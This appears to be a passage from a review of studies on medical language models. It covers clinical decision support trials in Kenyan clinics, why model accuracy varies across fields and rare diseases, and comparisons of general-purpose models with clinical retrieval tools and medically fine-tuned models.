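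Two tests without human participants failed to predict these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on MedQA questions about the same conditions where their users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants, and found different scenarios difficult than people did.

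The conversations took place between August and October 2024, so the models were already old when the study appeared. Newer models may generate better questions. The participants were healthy and worked from a written description. Real patients can describe the pain from experience, but they have no page listing the relevant facts and may be frightened.

### A second reader in Kenyan clinics

Clinicians at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, check their work with a tool called AI Consult. Most of them are clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship. AI Consult runs GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, in the background as they fill in the patient's record, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The prompt contains summaries of local guidelines and worked examples of each colour, so this is few-shot use.

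*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who were randomly given the tool with colleagues who were not. The total in the abstract is 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit came from rated a sample of 5,666 visits. The error rates below are calculated from the published reductions.

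| Part of the visit | Relative reduction in errors | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 10% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 57% | 49% |

Even when clinicians used the tool, the raters found a treatment error in about half of the visits. The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error (kappas of 0.22 to 0.29). They judged the written notes, which were longer when clinicians used the tool, so some of the improvement in history-taking may be better note-keeping. OpenAI, which sells the model, paid for the study, selected the raters, took part in the analysis and reporting, and employed several of the authors.

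The benefit depended heavily on how clinicians responded to red alerts. In the first weeks, they left them unresolved about as often as colleagues who couldn't see them. Penda then coached its staff and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% to 13%. The tool used GPT-4o throughout, although Penda also made it faster and adjusted its prompt during the early weeks.

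A separate trial tested whether patients benefited. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda and analysed data from 9,347 of their patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the research.

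Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public (2026) described this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. A co-author told the broadcaster that a trial would need about 139,000 people to settle the question. An independent panel rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians had the tool, so it probably improved their decisions, but nobody has shown that it improved patients' health.

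### What users leave out, and what they notice

Experts and laypeople leave out different facts. A pharmacist asking about the warfarin case would name both drugs in the first line, but the patient might not. An expert can also omit a fact because they take it for granted or never asked the patient about it. In three of the twelve safety reports that Korom and colleagues reviewed, AI Consult could not have helped because the clinician did not enter the crucial detail or the patient left early.

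Users also add things that can mislead a model. Some of Bean and colleagues' participants asked narrow questions that limited the possible answers, such as whether stress could be causing the symptoms. A clinician's working diagnosis might steer a model in the same way, though none of these studies measured that.

Expertise does not guarantee that clinicians will notice a wrong answer, though it should help. In Agweyu and colleagues' trial, the panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and ignored it in 232. The panel thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in 284 cases. The physicians in NOHARM likewise left out appropriate actions that their assistant had suggested. *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) describes an argument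 in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that clinicians' reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out.

Patients have even less basis for judging their care. In the first Penda study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, but it suggests that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they expected. Patients could therefore fail to question a chatbot that gives them the answer they hoped for.

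These studies don't measure how much the user's expertise matters, because none gave the same cases and the same model to both laypeople and clinicians. The Oxford participants worked on invented scenarios, while the Kenyan clinicians used a tool built for their clinics as they treated real patients. All the settings were close to primary care, so the results may not apply to cardiologists or oncologists.

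In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, Flashman (2026) argues for teaching the public how to use chatbots. Teaching could help people write fuller messages, but they will still omit facts that seem irrelevant to them, so the chatbot would have to ask for those facts.

Google tested a chatbot on 98 patients at a Boston clinic. It took their medical histories up to five days before an appointment while doctors watched. Its suggested diagnoses matched the confirmed one in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) adds that the doctors never had to stop a conversation on safety grounds, but corrected or added to as many as six conversations. The study had no comparison group, and Google's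 parent company paid for it. With 98 conversations, the true rate of dangerous ones could still be nearly 4%. Patients using a chatbot at home would also have no doctor watching.

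## What explains the differences between fields and levels

Researchers have proposed many reasons why language models do better in some fields than in others. A topic may be rare in the training text, or hard for people too. It may require judgement, depend on images or follow local rules. These causes often occur together. For example, a very rare disease appears in few documents, few doctors recognise it, and its early symptoms resemble those of common illnesses. A low score on rare diseases therefore doesn't show which cause is responsible. The most informative studies change one factor and keep the rest the same, but there are few of them.

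### How often a topic appears in the training text

If models learn facts from repetition in their training data, they should do worst on rare diseases and small specialties, and larger models should need fewer repetitions. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested this on general trivia in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* by counting the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, got 25% of questions right when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

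The researchers then trained a smaller model twice, once on all the text and once without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing those documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that had previously had many of them. The second model also had about 30% less text to learn from, which made it slightly worse overall, but the experiment is still the best evidence that frequency in the training text causes part of the difference. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia page were most accurate on the questions with few relevant documents, so those questions weren't harder in themselves.

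The medical evidence is mostly correlational. *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* (Yi, Lever and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on facts from a clinical terminology. Llama 2's accuracy was 17% lower on facts whose two terms appeared together in fewer than ten PubMed documents than on facts whose terms appeared together in at least 1,000. Rarity may not explain the whole drop, because many of the rare facts also had several correct answers, and a model could more easily be marked wrong for giving a different correct one.

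Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) found in *Diagnosing our datasets* that models were better at explaining abbreviations from hospital notes when the abbreviations appeared more often with their meanings in the training text (correlations of 0.56 to 0.72). "AVSS", short for "afebrile, vital signs stable", appears 10,766 times in one hospital's discharge notes, but only about 12 documents in Dolma, a huge public collection of training text, use it in that sense. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it wrong.

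An abbreviation's frequency in the hospital notes had almost no relationship to its frequency in the Dolma training text (a correlation of 0.15). A topic can therefore be routine in a hospital but rare in the training text, which may be one reason general-purpose models do better on examinations than on hospital administration.

The effect on abbreviations shrank quickly as models improved. On 100 questions about them, the smallest LLaMA model scored 54%, the largest 71% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96%. The effect on rare diseases has been more persistent. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, gave models lists of patients' findings, such as seizures or short stature, and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. Eight small open models put the right disease first for about 40% of patients whose disease affects at least one person in 100,000. For patients with rarer diseases,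 none exceeded 4.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger model, reached 18.6% on the rarer diseases and 22.4% with reasoning switched on.

The training text may explain this gap, but there is reason to look for other causes as well. When Jiang and colleagues compared diseases that appear equally often in text, the gap remained almost unchanged, though they had too few matched pairs to rule out training text as the cause.

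Models may contain more information about rare diseases than they use in diagnosis. In *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases*, Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025) asked six models to list the typical features of 10,892 diseases. For every model, the median overlap with experts' lists (features on both lists divided by features on either) was below 10%. Yet a diagnostic program ranked diseases nearly as well with the models' lists as with the experts' lists, while the models had limited accuracy when they diagnosed patients directly.

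Language models miss some genetic diagnoses that other software can make from the same findings. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 5,213 published cases of genetic disease. The best model, o1-preview from 2024, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 23.6% of cases, compared with 35.5% for Exomiser, an older program that matches a patient's findings against curated disease profiles. In at least 11.9% of cases, therefore, the listed findings were enough to rank the correct diagnosis first, but o1-preview did not.

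Frequency explains the differences between whole disciplines less well. In MediQAl, the French exam benchmark, o3 did best in genetics and worst in epidemiology, even though epidemiology has a very large literature.

### Questions that people find hard

A single scale from junior to expert could describe both models and people if the same things were hard for both. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely difficulty for models matches difficulty for people. It used the 839 valid four-option questions from Spain's January 2026 entrance examinations for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy.

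The study tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku), each with a neutral and an "expert" prompt, and ran each of the 12 configurations once. The best, GPT-5.2 at high effort with the neutral prompt, got 795 questions right (94.8%). The averages for candidates and models cover the 828 questions with complete results for both.

| Examination | Average candidate | Average of 12 configurations | Teachers' agreement with the official answers |
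|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 67.7% | 95.9% | 97.0% |
| Pharmacy | 65.6% | 94.6% | 93.7% |
| Nursing | 61.7% | 92.9% | 93.2% |
| Psychology | 55.2% | 89.8% | 88.1% |

At the level of whole examinations, candidates and models agree perfectly about which is hardest. Four examinations are very few, though, and the agreement is much weaker for individual questions. García-Hidalgo and colleagues ranked the questions by the share of candidates who got them right and again by the share of configurations that did. They compared the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation, which for n questions without ties is

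ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a question's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders about 0, and opposite orders −1. Suppose that candidates and models rank five questions, and that the question candidates find easiest comes fourth for the models, with the others otherwise in the same order. The differences are 3, 1, 1, 1 and 0, their squares add up to 12, and ρ is 1 − 72/120 = 0.40.

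The correlation for the Spanish questions was also 0.40, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.45. Part of the mismatch arises because the models did so well. All 12 configurations answered the same 668 of the 828 questions correctly, so those 668 can't be ranked by how hard they were for the models. To allow for this, García-Hidalgo and colleagues simulated models that had difficulty with the same questions as people but were better at every question by the same margin. The simulated correlation was 0.63, well above the observed 0.40.

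The simulation also predicted that all 12 configurations would correctly answer about 51 questions that fewer than half of the candidates got right, but the actual number was 147. Yet the models missed other questions that were no harder for people. If expertise were a single scale, a model at a given level would be expected to answer nearly every question below that level and struggle with those above it. Calling a model "junior" or "expert" is therefore a poor guide to which questions it will miss.

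Questions that were harder for human candidates were also somewhat harder for the models. The configurations averaged 72% on the tenth of questions that candidates found hardest and 100% on the easiest tenth. At least half of the configurations correctly answered every question that at least 80% of candidates got right, although the simulation also predicts this for models this strong.

All the candidates were applying for specialty training, so the study compares difficulty within one stage of education, not between student and specialist questions. The 12 configurations come from only two companies and behave similarly in many ways. But if difficulty for people predicts models' errors this loosely within one examination system, the level of training an examination is meant for is unlikely to predict them well.

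### Recall, judgement and missing information

The evidence is mixed on another common explanation, that models recall facts well but reason poorly about patients. Models scored about five points lower on MediQAl's reasoning questions. In the Spanish examinations, however, GPT-5.2 did best in medicine, where it got 202 of 203 questions right and its explanations were most often labelled as clinical reasoning. Claude Opus classified the explanations for 238 of GPT-5.2's correct answers, and gave that label to 62% of those in medicine, compared with 27% in nursing and 20% in pharmacy. No clinician checked the labels, and an explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

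*Counting Clues* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested a program that answers diagnosis questions without any reasoning. It counts how often each of a patient's symptoms appears near each possible diagnosis in a collection of training text, then picks the diagnosis with the best combined score. The program answered 46.7% of 719 US medical licensing questions correctly, and OLMo 7B, a small language model trained on the same collection, answered 44.1%. But both were correct on only 24.8% of the questions, slightly more than the 20.6% expected by chance, so the similar scores don't show that the language model was just counting.

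If clinical questions need more than association, the counting program should do worse on them. It scored 51.2% on basic science questions and 44.3% on clinical ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When the program used all the symptoms in a case instead of exactly five, it did slightly better on the clinical questions.

*Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* (2026) gives the distinction better support by comparing models trained on equal amounts of textbook-style and clinical text. Training on clinical text helped with clinical tasks and also gave competitive results on knowledge questions, while training on textbook-style text did little for clinical tasks. Knowing medicine and applying it to patients therefore seem to be partly separate skills for a model, and the type of training text affects them differently.

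Doctors also have to make decisions before they have all the facts. In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models on 8,567 rare-disease cases at two stages. GPT-5 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 57.1% of cases when it had only the information from a first visit, and in 81.0% when it also had laboratory and imaging results. The patients and diseases were the same at both stages, so the frequency of the diseases in training text can't explain the 24-point rise. Some of the results may have been enough to nearly identify the disease, because doctors had ordered those tests because they already suspected it.

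The models' diagnoses also varied widely when information was scarce. At the first visit, the models together proposed an average of 26.7 different diagnoses per case. Even when given the diagnosis and treatment, the general-purpose models predicted patients' overall outcome correctly in only 29% to 58% of cases.

Many of the RareLens cases came from published reports, which are usually tidier than hospital records and may have been in the training data. In *MIMIC-RD* (2026), which used real hospital records from 145 patients, leading models diagnosed rare diseases poorly. In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, four models were less accurate on a rare disease than on a common lung disease, even when given complete data. Because the study included only one disease of each kind, differences other than rarity could explain the result.

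Models may go wrong because they rely on different facts than doctors do. In the study of irrelevant details described earlier, Hao and colleagues also compared the sentences that medical trainees considered highly relevant with those that four models selected or relied on. Agreement ranged from 45% to 66%. Models often gave weight to an extreme but irrelevant laboratory value, and sometimes missed a subtle but relevant clue. The trainees are an imperfect standard, though, since people with medical training also disagree about what matters.

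Where experts disagree about the answer itself, no model can satisfy all of them. Suppose two specialists recommend the same treatment in a share a of cases. A model that gives one recommendation per case can match both of them in those cases and at most one of them in the rest, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed

a + (1 − a)/2 = (1 + a)/2

If the specialists agree in 70% of cases, no model can score above 85%, however much it improves. Disagreement probably lowers scores most on senior-level cases, because uncontroversial cases rarely need a senior opinion. It would also add to the variation among senior clinicians' scores, which makes comparisons with them less precise. No study has varied the amount of expert disagreement while keeping the cases otherwise similar, so nobody knows how much of the difference between levels it explains.

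### Images and numbers

In the Spanish medical examination, the researchers gave the models the images, and accuracy was 89.9% on the 24 questions with images and 96.6% on the others. They left the images out for nursing and pharmacy, where accuracy was 71.2% on 24 image questions and 95.1% on the rest. The models could evidently work out many of the answers from the text alone, which fits the small effect of images in the Japanese licensing examination.

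The missing images also made nursing look harder than it was. The 71.2% excludes ten nursing questions with images, because the candidates' results for them were unavailable. The published totals imply that GPT-5.2 at high effort got at most one of these ten right. Without them, its nursing score rises from 90.5% to between 94% and 95%, and its gap to medicine shrinks by nearly half. Much of the difference in overall scores therefore came from images the model never received rather than from weaker knowledge of nursing.

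Models have become much better at image questions when they can see the images. *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT* reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 26% of the image questions on the 2022 Spanish medical examination in English and 13% in Spanish, no better than guessing among four options. Four years later, the newer models reached 89.9% on the same examination's image questions, though with different pictures. Tests that depend more on the image are still harder, as the undergraduate radiology results showed.

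There is less evidence on whether some fields are harder because they involve more numbers. *Performance of large language models in numerical vs. semantic medical knowledge* (2024) separates numerical questions from questions about how medical concepts are related, and labels them by discipline and by how common the disease is. That design could answer the question, but the models it tested are out of date.

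More recent evidence about arithmetic is indirect. GPT-5's weakness at predicting death from tables of measurements, for example, may have little to do with arithmetic, because the conventional model that beat it had learned from patients with known outcomes. To measure the effect of poor arithmetic, researchers would have to separate arithmetic mistakes from mistakes in choosing what to calculate, such as using the wrong dosing formula.

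### Guidelines and languages

A model can't have learned a guideline that appeared after its training text was collected. C4, one of the public collections that Jia, Sontag and Agrawal examined, predates COVID-19, so even a very capable model trained only on C4 would have no information about COVID-19 vaccination. Local rules may be in the training text but outnumbered by other countries' rules, which may explain the mistakes about UK practice in the NHS medication reviews.

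For disputed medical claims, the balance of opinion in the training text seems to matter more than the amount. *Diagnosing our datasets* also covers 12 disputed or debunked claims. Among Dolma documents that took a side, 61% supported the claim that fluoride in drinking water causes cancer, and 66% supported magnet therapy for arthritis. None of the three small models with known training text denied either claim.

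The wording of the question had a large effect on how often four general-purpose models agreed with claims that medical evidence doesn't support. They agreed in 10% of their answers when asked whether there was any evidence for the claims, and in 31% when asked how the supposed effect worked. These models were old and small, and it is only an inference that a newer model would repeat the majority view on a guideline that specialists disagree about.

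The language of a question makes little difference to performance, at least for widely used languages. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues, 2025) found similar results in ten languages on 4,917 cases. GPT-4 did only slightly better on the text questions of the 2022 Spanish examination when they were in English. When Claude Opus classified 253 wrong answers from the 2026 examinations, it attributed none mainly to the Spanish language. Translation can still change individual answers, as happened with the question about flushing a newborn's line. The results also may not extend to languages with little training text.

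### Differences created by the measurement

Of the factors measured, model version affects examination scores the most, so two fields tested with different models can appear to differ when they don't. Small question sets can also create false differences. Several less obvious choices affect the results too.

The size of the gap between groups of diseases also depends on whether accuracy is averaged over patients or over diseases. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the small models were more than eight times as accurate on the less rare diseases as on the rarer ones when every patient counted equally, but two to six times as accurate when every disease counted equally. A few diseases can dominate an average over patients. In a slightly earlier version of the same patient collection, one disease had 462 patients, while half of the diseases had five or fewer.

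Missing answers can also distort comparisons. Reasoning appeared to raise DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy on the rarer diseases by 3.8 points, but the gain was only 1.9 points on the cases the model answered both with and without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 90.0% in nursing with the neutral prompt and 95.2% with the expert prompt, but the expert prompt probably caused little of the increase, because its total excluded the ten image questions with no candidate results.

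Answer keys are another source of error. Teachers disagreed with the official answer to 25 of 210 psychology questions but only 6 of 203 medical ones. Psychology also had the lowest average scores for both candidates and models, so some of its apparent difficulty may come from questions with more than one defensible answer. o3's weak results in psychiatry might have a similar cause, though the MediQAl data can't confirm it.

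Scores on free-text answers also depend on the judgement of whoever marks them. Reese and colleagues cite a study of 80 published cases in which two scorers gave the same mark only 66% of the time. To avoid this problem, Reese and colleagues used software to match each diagnosis to a standard list. They also accepted a general name for a disease when the correct answer was a subtype. A stricter rule would have lowered the scores for the same answers.

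### Which effects are large, and which will last

The effects come from different models and tests, so they can't be added together, but their sizes can be compared roughly.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Less rare and rarer diseases, small open models | about 35 points | Correlation |
| Trivia with many and few training documents, BLOOM | over 30 points | Correlation, supported by retraining |
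| Easiest and hardest tenth of Spanish questions | 28 points | Correlation |
| With and without test results, GPT-5 on rare diseases | 24 points | Same cases, information added |
| Other questions and those with images withheld | 24 points | Different questions |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on basic medical science | 23 points | Different studies |
| Other questions and those with images supplied | 7 points | Different questions |
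| Recall and reasoning questions in MediQAl | 5 points | Different questions |

Only the experiments that retrained models or added test results come close to isolating a cause. Experiments also support an effect from the wording of questions about disputed claims and from the choice of clinical or textbook training material, but in much narrower settings. The evidence that performance depends on how hard a question is for people or how rare a disease is remains correlational, even where the differences are large.

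Better models should make fewer errors on images and rare text, as they already do on the Spanish image questions and hospital abbreviations. They will probably make fewer errors on reasoning questions too. Improvement on the rarest diseases will take longer, since even DeepSeek-V4-Pro missed more than three-quarters of them.

Better training can't supply a test result that nobody has ordered or settle a question on which specialists disagree. A model will also keep missing new and local guidelines unless someone provides them. Measurement problems will matter more as scores rise. GPT-5.2 missed one question in the Spanish medical examination, and when scores are that high, a single error in the answer key can decide which field looks hardest.

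## Unadapted models against fine-tuned and retrieval-based ones

Some causes of uneven performance seem fixable. A developer can train a model on more medical text, teach it the rules of a task, or connect it to a library of guidelines. Wang, Li and colleagues recommend fine-tuning or retraining for hard biomedical tasks in their 2024 survey. The cleanest test of that advice is to compare the same model before and after the change. The most widely discussed studies of 2026 instead compare whole products from different companies, and their results conflict on whether adapted or unadapted ones are better.

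### Three general-purpose models and two clinical tools

In June 2026, Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues published *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* in *Nature Medicine*. They compared three general-purpose models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two chatbots for clinicians that search medical sources and base their answers on what they find. An earlier preprint with a similar title tested other models, so its figures differ. The MedQA and HealthBench scores below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, and the clinicians' ratings come from the *Peer Review File* published with the paper.

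| System | MedQA (500 questions) | HealthBench (500 items, out of 100) | Real clinical queries (100, rated 1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

On MedQA, Claude got 451 questions right and OpenEvidence got 448, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini's lead of 39 questions over OpenEvidence is much less likely to be due to chance.

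The most useful part of the study is its set of real queries, which clinicians at NYU Langone Health had typed into the hospital's secure version of GPT during their work. Twelve US clinicians rated the answers for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, with three rating each answer, and didn't know which system had written them. Google's AI Overview, the free summary that appears above search results, scored 3.27, about the same as the two clinical tools.

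The raters often gave the same answer different marks. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was only 0.10 to 0.20. But most disagreements were by a single point, and all 12 clinicians ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools. The systems didn't differ significantly in harmful content or invented facts. OpenEvidence's lowest mark was for clarity (2.84), and it drew 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers in the raters' notes.

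UpToDate's low average may instead come from its refusals. It refused to answer 19% of the queries, compared with 1% to 3% for OpenEvidence and the general-purpose models. If the raters gave every refusal the lowest mark, a 1, UpToDate's answers averaged about 3.68 ((3.17 − 0.19) ÷ 0.81), as good as Gemini's. If they gave each refusal a 2, its answers averaged 3.44. A tool that declines when it lacks good sources could therefore look worse than one that always answers.

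### What the reviewers objected to

The first version of the paper involved no clinicians and used only MedQA and HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the sole HealthBench grader. One reviewer pointed out that OpenAI had built HealthBench, the grader and GPT-5, one of the top-scoring models. The reviewer also objected that the general-purpose models might have been trained on both tests, which are public, and that the researchers had used the clinical tools through their websites but the general-purpose models through an API (a direct software connection).

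Vishwanath and colleagues responded by adding the 100 real queries, which had never been public. They also replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewer replied that some circularity remained, because the study tested these same three models. The authors accepted this and now treat the clinicians' ratings as their main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

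The researchers couldn't access the clinical tools and the general-purpose models in the same way, because the clinical tools had no public API. A reviewer suggested matching the answers for length or format, but the researchers declined, arguing that layout and length affect how useful an answer is in practice. That is reasonable for someone choosing a product, but it means the ratings mix medical quality with presentation. The products also weren't equally recent, because the researchers collected at least some of the clinical tools' answers to the two public benchmarks between September and November 2025, and the general-purpose models' answers in February 2026.

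According to Spichak, in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, OpenEvidence called for a retraction after the study's publication and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the study's authors had asked for access to its API to build a competing product, and that it had refused. Eric Oermann, one of the authors, replied that they had disclosed their relevant interests and stood by the study. UpToDate objected that the study had a small sample and that others couldn't reproduce it.

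### Why other studies rank them differently

By contrast, NOHARM, the benchmark of consultations with specialists, ranked retrieval tools for clinicians above the best general-purpose models. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the same ranking in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They asked 149 specialists to choose between pairs of anonymous answers to 620 questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence. For accuracy, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 25 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, while GPT-5.5's losses exceeded its wins by 21 points.

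OpenEvidence emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians and collected the data, although the authors don't work for the company and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Only 1.2% completed it. About half of the respondents had OpenEvidence accounts, but OpenEvidence also led by a smaller margin among the rest.

A fourth study, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tested ten systems in Chinese and found that their ranking depends on the task. OpenEvidence ranked seventh on short scenarios that stated the clinical question, but first on laboratory reports where the system had to identify the problem itself.

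| Study | Source of the questions | Who judged the answers | Access to clinical tools | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vishwanath and colleagues | Queries to a hospital's GPT | 12 clinicians, rating each answer | Website | General-purpose models |
| Wu and colleagues (NOHARM) | Consultations with specialists | AI grader using experts' ratings | API | Clinical tools |
| Feng and colleagues | Queries to OpenEvidence | 149 specialists, comparing pairs | API | OpenEvidence |
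| Zhao and colleagues | Scenarios and laboratory reports | AI grader using physicians' criteria | Website | Depended on the task |

In two of these studies, each kind of product did better on questions from its own users. Clinicians may ask a general chatbot and a reference tool different things, which could explain part of the disagreement. It can't explain all of it, because the results also conflict on HealthBench. OpenEvidence led by 14 points for accuracy on the 187 HealthBench questions that Feng and colleagues used, but trailed far behind on HealthBench in Vishwanath and colleagues' study.

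The scoring is another possible cause. Vishwanath and colleagues had AI models grade the HealthBench answers against a checklist, whereas Feng and colleagues had specialists compare two answers directly. When Feng and colleagues asked AI models to judge the same pairs, GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, and its rankings correlated slightly negatively with the specialists'. But the AI judges generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best, so grader bias probably isn't the whole explanation.

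Answer length and prompts affected the scores but did not reverse the rankings. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and every system did better on accuracy when its answer was longer. When Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, normal and detailed answers, scores rose by about 6 points out of 100 with each additional 1,000 characters. Adjusting for length hardly changed the rankings in their study or in NOHARM. Asking for complete answers narrowed the clinical tools' lead in NOHARM but did not eliminate it.

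How the tools were accessed may matter more. Wu and colleagues also tested some clinical products by hand, and every product tested both ways scored lower by hand than through the API, though the tests took place at different times. The same effect could have lowered the clinical tools' scores in Vishwanath and colleagues' study. The model versions also differed, and no study has changed these factors one at a time, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

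None of these comparisons tests retrieval by itself. The general-purpose models in the studies by Vishwanath and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues could search the web, so both studies compared different ways of finding and presenting sources. Adam Rodman, a physician and one of NOHARM's senior authors, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

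### Medical models and their base models

The effect of medical training is easier to isolate because many medical models started as general-purpose ones. Google built MedGemma by further training Gemma 3, a general-purpose model, on medical text and images. These accuracy figures come from *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, is a much larger general-purpose model.

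| Test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 52.4% | 64.1% | 93.9% |
| Expert-level text questions (MedXpertQA) | 11.6% | 14.2% | 43.1% |
| College biology | 77.8% | 70.8% | 98.6% |
| Skin images | 52.5% | 71.8% | 81.0% |
| Tissue slides | 37.1% | 69.8% | 42.7% |
| Retinal photographs | 14.4% | 64.9% | 27.7% |

On text tests, medical training usually helped the small model, but choosing a larger general-purpose model helped far more. MedGemma scored seven points lower than Gemma 3 in college biology, although Sellergren and colleagues write that it did better on every text test. A larger 27-billion-parameter version scored 86.2% on MedQA, compared with 74.9% for its base model, but it used extra computation while answering, so training may not account for the whole gain.

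The image results are the strongest argument for medical training, since MedGemma, a small medical model, beat a far larger general one on slides and retinal photographs. Google ran these tests itself, and the three image sets came from sources it had also used for training. But MedGemma also beat both other models on chest X-rays from a source it had not trained on, so familiar data isn't the only reason for its lead.

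Older medical models often gained nothing over the general models they were built from. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten medical language models with their base models, choosing the best prompt for each model. On questions about clinical notes, with three examples in the prompt, the medical version was significantly better in 27% of comparisons and significantly worse in 57%. After the researchers fine-tuned both versions on each test's training questions, the medical models led by an average of 1.6 points on questions of medical knowledge and had no significant lead on questions about notes.

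Jeong and colleagues also explain why developers had reported better results. Many had not tested whether a small gain could be due to chance, or had used the same prompt for the medical model and its base model. A prompt that suits the medical model can make the base model look worse than it is.

Newer medical models do better on benchmarks, but the gains are uneven. In *Medmarks* (2026), most of six recent medical models beat their base models. In *MeditronFO*, medical fine-tuning raised average exam scores by 3 to 5 points for three of six models and made no clear difference to the other three. General ability fell in four of the six, mostly because they became worse at following instructions. One of them, Apertus-70B, gained 10 points on HealthBench, but only about 5 when the score was adjusted for its longer answers.

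Better examination scores don't guarantee better work with patient records. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on tasks from real records. Several medical models, including MedGemma 4B, did worse than their base models on these tasks, even though they had improved on examinations. The paper suggests that medical training sets contain too many examination questions and synthetic cases, and too few real records.

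### Training for one task, and looking things up

Fine-tuning for a single task has a better record than general medical training. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation* (Patel, Khand and colleagues, 2026), a review led from the Mayo Clinic, covers 35 studies: seven on fine-tuning, 17 on retrieval and 11 that combined several methods. Patel and colleagues rated 25 of the studies at high risk of bias and only one at low risk, and they advise reading the results as showing the direction of a benefit rather than its size.

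Fine-tuning worked best when the model had to sort cases into a few categories, and sometimes it needed little data. After training on 20 labelled heart tracings, GPT-4o detected weak pumping of the heart with 79.9% accuracy, better than the average clinician. A network built only for this task did better, at 89.1%. The extraction and coding results described earlier also favour training on the task itself.

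Retrieval helped most when the answer was in a specific guideline. With the European guideline on acute coronary syndromes, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.1% to 92.1%, and DeepSeek R1's from 78.9% to 94.7%. All four percentages match whole numbers of answers out of 38, so the test probably had 38 questions, and the gains were eight and six more correct answers. In another study, a chatbot with a curated reading list improved from 48% to 87% at grading injuries on scans, but only from 93% to 100% at diagnosing them. Grading depends on a published scale, so being able to look it up helps.

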